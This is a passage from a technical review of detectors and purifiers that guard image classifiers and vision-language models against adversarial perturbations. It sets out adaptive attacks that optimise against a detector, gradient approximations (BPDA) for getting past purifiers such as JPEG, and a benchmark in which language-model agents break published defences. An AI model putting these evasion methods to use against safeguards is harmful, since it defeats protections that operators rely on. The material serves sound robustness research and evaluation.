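An attacker who has the protected model's parameters, or who computes the perturbation on a substitute model, does not need to query the protected model. That model then receives a single image, so a filter has no earlier queries to examine and has to recognise the perturbation in the image itself.

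## Neural detectors for perturbed images

A small perturbation computed from a model's gradient contains no text to read or trigger to match, but it may leave traces that a second network can learn to detect. Researchers have looked for these traces in the image's pixels and statistics, in the protected model's inner layers, and in a vision-language model's responses to text. Most of the resulting detectors score very well against standard attacks. The value of such a score depends on whether the detector was trained on that attack and whether the attacker was trying to evade the detector.

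### The first designs

The most direct approach is to train a second classifier on the pixels. Gong, Wang and Ku did this in 2017. They attacked an ordinary classifier, added the resulting images to the originals, and trained a separate network to tell the two groups apart. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this kind of detector failed on attacks whose perturbation size ε differed from the one used in training, especially when it was smaller.

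Grosse and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial inputs. They trained a first classifier as usual, attacked it with several methods, and then trained a new classifier on the original data and the adversarial examples, all labelled as the extra class. An attack on the new classifier fails if the classifier assigns the image to the extra class or gives it its original label. The drawback is that the operator has to retrain the protected model, which a separate filter avoids.

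Metzen and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to one of an image classifier's inner layers. The detector's input is the layer's activations, the numbers the layer computes from the image. They first trained the classifier on clean images, then computed one adversarial example for each training image. Next, they froze the classifier's parameters and trained the detector, using the cross-entropy loss, to tell the clean images from the adversarial ones. They also trained the detector on attacks designed to fool both it and the classifier.

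All three designs detected the simple attacks then in use almost perfectly. Carlini and Wagner later re-evaluated them with stronger attacks, which the next section describes.

### Statistics of the image

A detector can also work from a short list of measurements. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, describe each image with 51 numbers:

- 39 numbers describe how sharply, and in which directions, brightness changes between neighbouring pixels.
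- Nine come from a Fourier transform, which separates broad shapes from fine detail and measures how much of each the image contains.
- Two measure edges and texture.
- One measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images.

A small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then labels the image as clean or attacked. For each type of attack, Yang and colleagues used 3,000 attacked and 3,000 clean images, and trained on 60% of them. The detector needs no access to the protected model. The Fourier measurements strongly influenced its decisions, which fits the idea that perturbations tend to add fine, noise-like detail.

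Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that perturbations shift these measurements. If φ(x) is the list of 51 numbers for image x, they show that

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖² ≥ δ₁² + δ₂²

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes in two of the measurements. This is true of any change to any image, because the distance over all 51 numbers includes the distance over those two. It would also hold for an attack that left both measurements exactly as they were, with δ₁ and δ₂ equal to zero. The result therefore does not establish that an attack has to be visible in the measurements.

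### Activations of the protected model

A perturbation that barely changes the pixels must have a large effect by the time the classifier reaches its answer, so the classifier's inner layers seem a better place to look for it. An early detector by Li and Li used statistics of the classifier's convolution filters, which respond to local patterns in the image. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that it caught more than 85% of the adversarial images from two sources. But a large change in the activations doesn't necessarily make them unusual. If an attacked image of a panda produces activations just like those of a real gibbon, the detector can't tell the two apart.

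Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, examine how a classifier's activations at different depths relate to one another. They compress the activations from each of four stages into a vector of 128 numbers. The four vectors form a graph, with stronger connections between more similar vectors. A network passes information along the connections twice, then computes a score from the vectors and the pattern of connections. The training attacks use ten gradient steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

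GraphRectify's main purpose is to keep a detector usable when the operator replaces the classifier. Without adaptation, a detector moved to a new classifier had an average AUROC of 0.299, below the 0.5 of random guessing, because it had learned patterns specific to the old network. GraphRectify adjusts the new classifier's vectors, using the old classifier's vectors for the same image as a guide, so the operator has to run both classifiers on every image.

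*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, an attack detector for models that answer questions about images. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which represents a layer's activations as a combination of at most 64 features from a collection of 32,768. The autoencoder trains on 500,000 attack-free samples and learns only to reconstruct the activations.

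Attacks come in afterwards, when the detector's makers choose which features to watch. They run 800 clean and 100 attacked images through the model and keep the 256 features whose activity increases most on the attacked ones. The score of a new image is

N(x) = (1/|T|) · Σₜ Σᵢ 1[aᵢₜ(x) > 0]

where T is the set of image pieces that the model processes, and aᵢₜ is the activity of feature i on piece t. In words, the score is the average number of watched features active on each piece. The main version of SAEgis averages the scores from three layers.

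The researchers set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 2% on 100 clean images, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be 5%. They also tried the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a score, as in ordinary anomaly detection, but it differed negligibly between clean and attacked images.

### Responses to text prompts

Some vision-language models, such as CLIP, turn images and texts into vectors that are similar when the text fits the image. To classify an image, the model compares it with texts like "a photo of a ship" and picks the best match. An attack only has to change which of these texts matches best, but it may also change how well the image matches other texts in ways the attacker didn't plan.

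*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It summarises the responses in 43 numbers, most of which are simple statistics for each of the seven categories. Others measure whether related prompts get similar responses, how far the responses are from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. A small network is trained on these numbers, using labelled examples, to classify images as clean or attacked.

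The stability measurements helped most. In one test with a false-positive rate of 5%, the category statistics alone caught 74.1% of attacks. Adding the stability measurements raised this to 88.3%, and the full profile reached 92.9%. But the model has to process four versions of every image, which takes about 29 milliseconds, compared with 6 for a detector that uses only the model's confidence.

### Testing a batch of images together

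*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids training on attacks by comparing a batch of incoming images Y with a reference set of clean images X. It computes two statistics from the activations of the protected model's last hidden layer.

The first compares how spread out the two sets are. Let k(a, b) be the similarity of two images' activations, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The spread of a set is then

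V(Z) = 1 − (average of k over all pairs of different images in Z)

and the statistic is (V(X) − V(Y))². The second statistic measures stability. Zhou and colleagues add 200 different patterns of faint random noise to each image and record how the activations vary. Adversarial images often lie close to a boundary between classes, where the activations should be less stable.

To set the threshold, the detector pools the batch and the reference set and repeatedly divides the images at random into groups of the original sizes. It flags the batch if the combined statistic for the real division is among the highest 5% of the values from all the divisions. This limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches, provided harmless images come from the same distribution as the reference set. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of harmless images with a slight natural shift from CIFAR-10, the two statistics, used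 separately, flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of batches.

The method works best when most images in a batch have been attacked. When 10 of the 50 images in a batch were attacked, USAD flagged only 35% of batches. The method is therefore useful for detecting sustained attacks, but it offers little protection against an attacker who needs to get only one image through.

### Results in three kinds of test

Most of these tests use a few standard attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, moving back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack looks for a small perturbation that makes a wrong class score highest. AutoAttack combines four attacks.

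The rows of the table use different measures, so they are not directly comparable. FeatureLens reports accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and SAEgis reports the share of attacks it catches. The rows for the response profiles and GraphRectify give AUROC. USAD reports how often it flags a batch of 50 images when all of them are adversarial.

| Detector | Attack used in training | Unseen attacks | Attacks aimed at the detector | Budget |
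|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens | 97.8–99.9% | 86.2–99.6% | not tested | not given in the main text |
| SAEgis | 91–100% | 90–99% | not tested | not stated |
| Response profiles | 0.91–1.00 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.77–0.86 | 0.04 or 0.03 (about 10/255 or 8/255) |
| GraphRectify | not reported | not reported | 0.84–0.91 | 8/255 |
| USAD | no attack training | 98.7–100% | 100% (5 steps), 44.8% (200 steps) | 4/255, except in the 200-step attack |

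Scores on unseen attacks are nearly as good as on familiar ones, but they depend on the threshold and the type of image. One version of FeatureLens trained on C&W images classified only 86.2% of images correctly on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. Its AUROC there was 0.992, which means it ranked the images almost perfectly, so a different threshold would have corrected many of the errors.

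SAEgis had a similar problem when the subject of the images changed. In one test, with features and a threshold chosen on medical images, it still caught every attack on ordinary photographs. But its precision implies that it also flagged about 22 of the 100 clean photographs, instead of the intended two.

Detection also becomes harder as the perturbation budget shrinks. At 1/255, USAD flagged between 22% and 81% of hostile CIFAR-10 batches, depending on the attack. Hou and Liu showed that a budget this small can still harm an undefended classifier. In tests by Yang and colleagues on images designed to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests, FeatureLens's accuracy fell from 98.2% with no limit on the perturbation to 86.8% at 16/255. They did not test smaller budgets for these images.

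The FeatureLens and SAEgis papers report no results against an attacker who knows about the detector. The papers on the other three detectors do, and two of those detectors perform clearly worse against such an attacker. On CIFAR-10, the response-profile detector had an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher against PGD, C&W and an attack called Flow. When the attacks also targeted the detector, its AUROC fell to 0.82, 0.79 and 0.77, respectively. Vashagh and Razavi-Far say little about how these attacks balanced fooling the classifier against evading the detector, so it is hard to judge whether a better attack would have lowered the scores further.

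USAD's two adaptive tests differ greatly in strength. The first used PGD with only five steps, and USAD flagged 81.8% of batches of 10 and every batch of 50. The second used a C&W attack with 200 steps, and USAD flagged only 44.8% of batches of 50, even though every image in them was adversarial. The C&W perturbations had an average L2 size of 0.072, well below the usual budget of 0.5. PFD, a recent detector for single images, caught none of the images in the same kind of attack, so testing batches did help.

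GraphRectify has the opposite gap, with results only for attacks aimed at the detector. Its average AUROC was 0.877, and at the default threshold it classified 70.8% of images correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Oddly, its AUROC was higher against a 100-step attack (0.912) than against a single-step one (0.836). A longer attack should do at least as well as a short one, because it has more chances to improve the image.

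This may be because the attacks give equal, fixed weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. They can keep making the classifier more wrong after it has already chosen a wrong class, instead of evading the detector. Some single-step images may also have evaded the detector without fooling the classifier, which would make that attack look better than it was. Either way, 0.877 is probably too optimistic an estimate of what GraphRectify can withstand.

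### What unseen attacks have in common

An attack can be absent from a detector's training data and still resemble the attacks in it. Many standard attacks, including PGD, are variations on the fast gradient sign method. MI-FGSM, another variant, adds momentum so that each step partly continues in the direction of the last. All of these attacks raise the same loss, and they often keep raising it after the classifier misclassifies the image. They also tend to change many pixels by nearly the maximum amount allowed. A detector trained on PGD images can learn these patterns and recognise them in MI-FGSM images.

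SAEgis provides direct evidence of such overlap. Two of its three test attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, activate almost the same features, probably because they have similar designs. SAEgis therefore does not count choosing features with one and testing on the other as a test on an unseen attack. For that test, it chose the features with an older attack, SSA-CWA, which has less in common with the other two in the deeper layers. A detector using only the layer that connects vision to language then caught 28% to 58% of the newer attacks, while one using an early vision layer, which responds to edges and fine texture, caught 83% to 98%. The newer attacks differed from SSA-CWA in their overall effect on the model, but their fine texture was similar enough for the detector to catch them.

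The model's confidence can also help reveal an attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a detector that uses only the probability of the winning class. For one model on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, its AUROC was at least 0.994 against all five attacks. But an attacker can choose how confident the model should be in the wrong answer. C&W has a setting for how far ahead the wrong class must be, and the detector's AUROC against C&W on CIFAR-10 was only 0.70 for the same type of model.

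The best evidence that detectors can catch attacks they weren't trained on comes from Flow, an attack that bends the image slightly instead of adding noise to the pixels. Response-profile detectors trained only on PGD had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.97 against Flow, so they had learned more than the texture of PGD noise. However, Flow, like PGD, uses the gradient of the same classifier, and it is not designed to keep the response profile normal.

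Many different perturbations within the budget may fool the classifier on the same image. An attack program returns one of them, and the perturbations it returns for different images tend to share patterns characteristic of that program. Testing a detector on several programs measures how often it catches the perturbations they produce. An attacker needs only one perturbation that fools the classifier and keeps the detector's score below the threshold, and a program that doesn't take the detector's score into account isn't designed to search for one.

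## What happens when the attacker also optimises against the detector

An attacker who has the detector can search for an image that fools both the detector and the classifier. A neural detector is differentiable, so the gradient of its score shows how to change the image to make it look more harmless to the detector. The attacker adds the score to the attack's objective and runs the same kind of search as before.

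### The joint objective

In its general form, the attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · [ℓ_F(x + δ) + ℓ_D(x + δ)]

- The first term is the squared L2 size of the perturbation, which keeps the new image close to the original x.
- The loss ℓ_F falls as the protected model F moves towards the wrong class.
- The loss ℓ_D falls as the detector's score drops towards its threshold.
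- The constant c sets how much the two losses count against the size of the change.

Carlini and Wagner find c by binary search. If c is too small, the minimum is an almost unchanged image that still gets its correct label. If c is too large, the attack changes the image more than it needs to. An attacker with a fixed budget can drop the first term and instead move the image back inside the budget after every step, as PGD does.

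Carlini and Wagner's loss for the classifier is

ℓ_F(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i and t is the wrong class that the attacker has chosen. The loss is positive while any other class still beats t. Once t leads by κ, the loss stops falling, and the search can concentrate on evading the detector and shrinking the change. A matching loss for the detector is max(z(x′) − τ, 0), where z is the detector's logit and τ its threshold, because this is zero for any image the detector lets through. Without such limits, an attack can waste effort on making a wrong answer even more wrong, as may have happened in the tests of GraphRectify.

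When the detector is a separate network, Carlini and Wagner merge it with the classifier into one function G, which acts as a classifier with an extra class, N + 1, for attacks:

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes

G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

The detector's logit Z_D is positive when it flags the image. Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 8. If Z_D is 0.5, the extra class has the highest logit, 12, but if Z_D is −0.5, its logit is only 4 and the classifier's own top class remains highest. Any image that G puts in the wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector, so an attack program written for classifiers works on the pair without modification.

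The formula also keeps the extra logit on roughly the same scale as the others. If a loss varies by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single value of c works throughout, and the search can fail even though adversarial images exist.

There is no guarantee that one perturbation can fool both the classifier and the detector. But the attacker can adjust 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the detector adds only one score to keep low. A later section examines how much the number of values matters.

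### The tests of 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers, mainly on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They chose in advance which wrong class the classifier should output, and set no limit on the size of the perturbation. They measured the mean L2 size of the smallest perturbations they could find, with and without the detector. A good detector would have forced them to make much larger changes.

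The table shows five of the methods. The filter-unaware attack is Carlini and Wagner's own, which is stronger than the attacks most of the detectors' makers had used.

| Detector | Images | Filter-unaware attacks caught | Mean change without the detector | Mean change in the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacks (Grosse) | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network on the pixels (Gong) | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
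| Network on an inner layer (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of activations (Feinman) | MNIST | most, no figure given | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Variation under dropout (Feinman) | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Variation under dropout (Feinman) | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.22 | 1.1 |

On MNIST, the first two detectors caught nearly every non-adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time, with only 10% and 13% more distortion than on an undefended classifier. The detectors did not work on photographs, though their makers had not claimed they would. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of non-adaptive attacks required flagging 40% of clean images as well, and adaptive attacks needed less than 5% more distortion than on an undefended classifier.

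The detector that Metzen and colleagues attached to an inner layer caught 99% of simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against the stronger attack that ignored the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false-positive rate of 28%. The attack that also optimised against the detector defeated it completely. Its perturbations had to be 34% larger, but their L2 size of 0.227 was still less than half the usual budget of 0.5, and people could not tell the images from the originals.

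Some of the other detectors relied on features of the dataset rather than signs of an attack. Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much natural images vary along them. In adversarial digits, the last patterns had unusually large weights. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST and which a typical attack brightens slightly. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where the borders are not black, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images.

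Feinman and colleagues' density detector measures how close an image's activations are to those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. In 80% of cases, the attacked image scored as more typical of its new class than the original image did of its original class. The detector worked better on digits, where an attack designed to evade it had to change the images enough for people to start noticing.

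Carlini and Wagner also tried a statistical test that compares a whole batch of images with clean ones. It did not detect 100 attacked digits, or even 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images, and they doubted that such tests could work without major changes. That now looks too pessimistic, because Zhou and colleagues report that a later version of the test, which compares the classifier's activations, flagged about 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, though only 59% of batches of 20.

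Carlini and Wagner found that methods that add another neural network were the least effective of those they tried. They thought this unsurprising, since an attack that can fool one network should be able to fool two.

### When the gradient misleads the evaluator

An adaptive attack can fail because the detector is good or because the attack is bad, and the two are easy to confuse. Carlini and Wagner nearly confused them when testing Feinman and colleagues' second detector. This detector runs the classifier about 30 times, using dropout to switch off different random parts of the network each time, and flags the image if the outputs vary too much.

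The first adaptive attack used the merged function G, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. The attack did poorly because the detector computes the variation from the classifier's probabilities instead of its logits, so the size of the variation changed by orders of magnitude and no value of c worked. An evaluator who stopped after this attack would have wrongly reported that the detector was fairly robust.

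The second attack minimised the classifier loss summed over several sampled versions of the network, each with a fixed set of parts switched off. If every version gives the same wrong answer, the detector has no variation to measure. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Dropout was still the strongest of the ten defences. On CIFAR-10, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, with a mean L2 size of 1.1. Carlini and Wagner counted this as a success for the attack because people could not see the changes. But the mean is more than twice the L2 budget that later became usual, and many of these attacks would count as failures under that budget. An untargeted attack would need smaller changes because it can use whichever wrong class is easiest to reach.

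Researchers call the general problem gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients: a step in the defence, such as rounding the pixel values, blocks or distorts the gradient, so an attacker who follows it does not find an adversarial image even when one is close by. Carlini and colleagues, who built AutoAdvExBench, consider this the most common reason for false claims of robustness. In 2018, Carlini, Athalye and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that most of the defences against adversarial examples at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, did not work.

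An evaluator can check for misleading gradients in several ways:

- A single step along the gradient should already fool the model on some images. AutoAdvExBench makes this a separate stage before any longer attack.
- An attack with more steps should do at least as well as one with fewer. The GraphRectify results fail this check.
- An attack that uses no gradients should not beat one that does. Carlini and colleagues note that many defences fall to gradient-free search alone.
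- With no limit on the perturbation, nearly every attack should succeed, because the attacker could replace the whole image with an ordinary picture of another class.

Attackers also need to be careful when they replace a blocked gradient. In one AutoAdvExBench run, a language model wrapped a non-differentiable step in code that returned the sum of the input pixels as its gradient. The attack ran because this value was not zero, but it gave no useful direction for changing the image.

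Independent checking is harder when researchers do not release their code. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten defences they tested because the code was not public, even after they wrote to the researchers.

### A detector trained against adaptive attacks

The detectors of 2017 mostly learned from attacks on the classifier alone. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a detector on attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector. Their detector, the verifier V, is a second image classifier that starts as a copy of the protected classifier F. F stays fixed while V learns.

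For each training image x with true class y, the training program picks a wrong class r. It then takes seven gradient steps, within a budget of 8/255, towards an image u that minimises

ℓ(F(u), r) − ℓ(V(u), y) + 0.05 · S(u, r)

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The first term is small when the classifier labels the image r. The second has a minus sign, so it is small when the verifier gives the true class a low probability. The third is small when the classifier's activations match the "signature" of class r, a set of up to 256 activations that best separate real members of the class from attacks that imitate it. The verifier then learns to give u its true label and to keep matching the original classifier on clean images.

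In use, the classifier chooses a class, and the detection score is 1 minus the probability the verifier assigns that class. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each class so that the verifier rejects about 5% of clean calibration images. The signatures are not used at this stage.

The bypass rate for each attack is the share of 1,000 images that the verifier accepted. Every image had fooled the classifier into giving a class chosen in advance, and was confirmed to be within the budget. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains ten classes of objects and animals.

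| Images | False-positive rate | Bypass rate, L-infinity attacks (budget 8/255) | Bypass rate, L2 attack (budget 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.55% | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN | 5.13% | 56–57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 5.32% | 51% | 38% |

The L-infinity figures cover three attacks. The verifier was trained on only one of them, PGD, but did about equally well against all three, so it had not merely learned to detect features specific to PGD. However, the three attacks are closely related, and one of them ends with PGD steps.

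The L2 results probably differ so much because of image size. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only 1.74, so the L2 budget of 3.0 allowed considerably larger changes than the verifier had been trained for. That budget is also six times the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, so the 96% comes from a harsh test. On STL-10 images, which are 96 by 96 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 5.2, so a budget of 3.0 was more restrictive. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the images at full size, this could explain why the L2 attack did worse than the L-infinity attacks on STL-10.

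Four other detectors, two that use the classifier's output and two that use its activations, did far worse when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each of them directly. Their bypass rates were between 97% and 100% on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, their AUROCs were between 0.006 and 0.030, so they almost always scored an attacked image as more normal than a clean one.

An operator might respond by flagging images that look too normal, but the attacker could then aim for the middle of the range. Carlini and Wagner had already done this with the density detector. Their detector loss fell to zero once the image scored as well as the median training image, so minimising it did not push the score any further.

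Most of the improvement came from training against adaptive attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left it out, the bypass rate of PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8% in the one run that tested this. The signatures did not help with detection. Removing them lowered the mean bypass rate over three runs from 57% to 51%, although the verifier also labelled fewer clean images correctly.

The verifier is thus close to an ordinary adversarially trained classifier, except that the operator uses it to check another classifier instead of replacing it. The verifier labels only 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the protected classifier. Keeping both lets the operator use the more accurate classifier's answers, but the system rejects about one clean image in 18.

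That false-positive rate is too high for a service that attackers rarely target. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the verifier caught 21.5% of the PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and 1.4% of the L2 attacks. Even at the looser threshold, an attacker who can submit two different images would get at least one past it about 82% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed these attacks against their own detector, and a better attack could only raise the bypass rate.

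### Automating the attack

Adapting an attack to a particular defence used to take an expert, which gave unusual defences some practical protection. AutoAdvExBench measures how much of this work language models can do, using 51 implementations of published defences. The model gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that perturbs the images within a budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10). A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

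In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. In the version that Carlini and colleagues published that July, Claude Opus 4 broke 30%, and several agents together broke 37%. But the agents together broke 87% of the 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as clean teaching exercises.

That gap suggests that messy code stopped the agents more often than robustness did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, and obtained gradients for only 22. Its single-step attack succeeded on 13 and its full attack on 11. No model in the first version broke any of the 16 defences that use an early release of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this release does not have. A defence that survived these agents may therefore have no robustness.

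Both sets of results are for models from 2025 or earlier. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the percentages probably understate what current models could break. Agents can now design new attack algorithms, some of which outperform more than 30 earlier methods in tests of jailbreaking and prompt injection. Even in the first version, an attempt on one defence cost only $0.51 to $3.74.

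Human researchers have shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences do not work. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes progress as slow even on small perturbations, and attributes this partly to evaluations that were not rigorous. Automated attacks that need few resources could at least help with the evaluations, because the makers of a detector could run them before publishing.

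### Attackers who do not have the detector

In the attacks so far, the attacker has the detector's parameters. Defenders can fairly reply that real attackers usually know less. Carlini and Wagner tested this weaker case, with attackers who had to build their own copy of the detector.

In the first test, the defender and the attacker each trained a classifier with Grosse and colleagues' extra class, using separate halves of the MNIST training images. An attack computed only on the attacker's model fooled the defender's model 98% of the time, with a mean change of 5.3. Without any detector, the attack also succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean change of 5.1.

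Keeping the parameters secret made the attack harder, since an attacker who knew them needed a distortion of only 2.26. But hiding an undefended classifier's parameters had nearly the same effect, and the detector added only 4% to the distortion needed.

In the second test, the attacker had the classifier's parameters and lacked only those of the detector that reads the classifier's inner layers. Attacks on a copy of the detector fooled the real one 84% of the time. Raising κ, which makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer, increased this to 98% but made the changes to the images 28% larger. Carlini and Wagner give these figures for MNIST, although the detector was designed for CIFAR-10. Against the density detector, an attacker with a separate 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge.

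These attackers still knew the type of detector and had similar training data. An attacker who has to guess the design would probably do worse, but detectors for different classifiers may have much in common. Vashagh and Razavi-Far could reuse part of GraphRectify after changing the classifier, although this doesn't show that an attack on one detector would fool another.

Secrecy helps more against attackers who can only send queries. Lee and colleagues observed that OARS, the adaptive attack on their query-history detector, could produce adversarial images only by adding substantial noise, which they argue makes such attacks useless in practice. However, an attacker who works on a substitute model avoids this problem.

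A detector's parameters are also hard to keep secret. Many detectors are free to download, including the 15 prompt-injection detectors in an earlier section, and an operator who uses one unchanged has no secret parameters.

An attacker who knows every parameter of the dropout detector still cannot predict which parts of the network it will switch off for the next image, so the perturbation has to work for nearly all the possible choices. Carlini and Wagner found that this randomness made an attack with full knowledge almost as hard as an attack on a hidden model, and they considered randomisation the most promising direction for future defences. The defence is weaker when adversarial images transfer more often between the random versions of the network, and in Carlini and Wagner's tests the images transferred often enough for the attack to succeed 98% of the time.

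## Filters that clean the image instead of rejecting it

A purifier must disable an attack but need not recognise it. To defeat a purifier g that protects a model f, the attacker needs a perturbation δ of the image x that makes f(g(x + δ)) wrong. Unlike a backdoor trigger, an adversarial perturbation has no fixed pattern, so the attacker can search for one that still works after purification.

### Smoothing and JPEG compression

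The simplest purifiers replace each pixel with an average of its neighbours, which weakens fine, noise-like detail but also blurs edges. JPEG compression is more selective. It divides the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from broad to fine. It then divides each weight, or coefficient, by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Lower quality settings use larger steps, which remove more detail.

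Rounding can cancel a perturbation completely. Suppose the step size is 20 and a coefficient of the clean image is 47. Dividing gives 2.35, which rounds to 2, so the decoded image has a coefficient of 40. The attacker has to raise the coefficient to 50 before the rounded value changes, and any smaller increase has no effect. In general, if Q is the step size and r is the difference between the coefficient and its rounded version, JPEG cancels every change d for which

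|d| < Q/2 − |r|

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to predict how much of a perturbation JPEG would cancel. The predictions correlated weakly with the measured robustness (0.19 and 0.26 on two tasks), so rounding is only part of the explanation.

Rounding also blocks the gradient, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output exactly as it was. Attackers have a standard way around this, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real purifier to obtain u = g(x), but compute the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged:

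∇ₓ ℓ(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ ℓ(f(u), y)

An attacker can approximate the gradient of a purifier g by using the gradient of the identity function, which works well if the cleaned image g(x) is close to the input x. The attacker can also train a network to imitate the purifier and use that network's gradient.

JPEG compression stops most attacks only when the attacker does not expect it. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ImageNet photographs with an attack budget of 4/255. A classifier with JPEG in front of it labelled 70.3% of clean images correctly, and 65.7% under an attack that ignored the filter. Accuracy fell to 18.7% when the attack computed gradients as if JPEG left the image unchanged, and to 5.2% when it used gradients from a network that imitates JPEG.

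An attacker who expects compression but doesn't know the exact setting can prepare for a range of settings. Lin and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 20 on photographs containing text. Accuracy was 66.9% against a set of attacks that included one prepared for qualities of 60 to 95. It fell to 57.1% when they added an attack prepared for qualities down to 10.

### Autoencoders and learned compression

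An autoencoder can learn which details to discard. A denoising autoencoder trains on pairs of a clean image x and a noisy copy y = x + σz, where z is random noise and σ sets its strength, and minimises the squared difference between its output and x. The best possible output is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, give the formula for it:

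E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y)

Here p_σ is the probability density of noisy images. The ideal denoiser thus moves an image towards regions where such images are more common. This should help if a perturbation has pushed the image into an unusual region. However, the autoencoder learns to remove random noise, and an adaptive attacker computes a perturbation that the autoencoder will not remove.

Modern learned image compressors are autoencoders too. Some are trained only to minimise the difference from the original, while others are also trained to make the result look realistic, for instance by adding plausible leaves to a tree whose texture was lost in compression. Räber and colleagues found the realistic kind harder to attack. With a compressor called CRDR, accuracy under a 400-step attack at 4/255 was 19.2% on the realistic setting and 7.7% on the less realistic one. Under a ten-step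 attack, accuracy on the realistic setting was 36.1%, so testing with only ten steps would have made it look almost twice as robust.

Another compressor, Hyperprior, appeared nearly invulnerable, with 78.7% accuracy on clean images and 78.8% under an attack that used the compressor's own gradients. But the attack did about as well when Räber and colleagues replaced those gradients with random numbers, so the gradients had not helped the attack. With gradients from an imitation network, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

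### Diffusion purifiers

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, are the most successful purifiers so far. Training starts from the opposite process. Step t fades the image slightly and adds a little random noise zₜ:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · zₜ

The number βₜ sets how much noise the step adds. All the steps up to t combine into one formula:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z

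Here x₀ is the original image, z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱₜ is the product of (1 − β) over the first t steps. As t grows, ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 and the image disappears into the noise. A network ε_θ learns to predict z from xₜ. To go back one step, the model subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales the image and adds a smaller amount σₜ of fresh noise z′:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)] + σₜ z′, where αₜ = 1 − βₜ

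A purifier adds noise to the incoming image up to a chosen level and then runs the reverse steps from there, whereas a generator runs them from pure noise.

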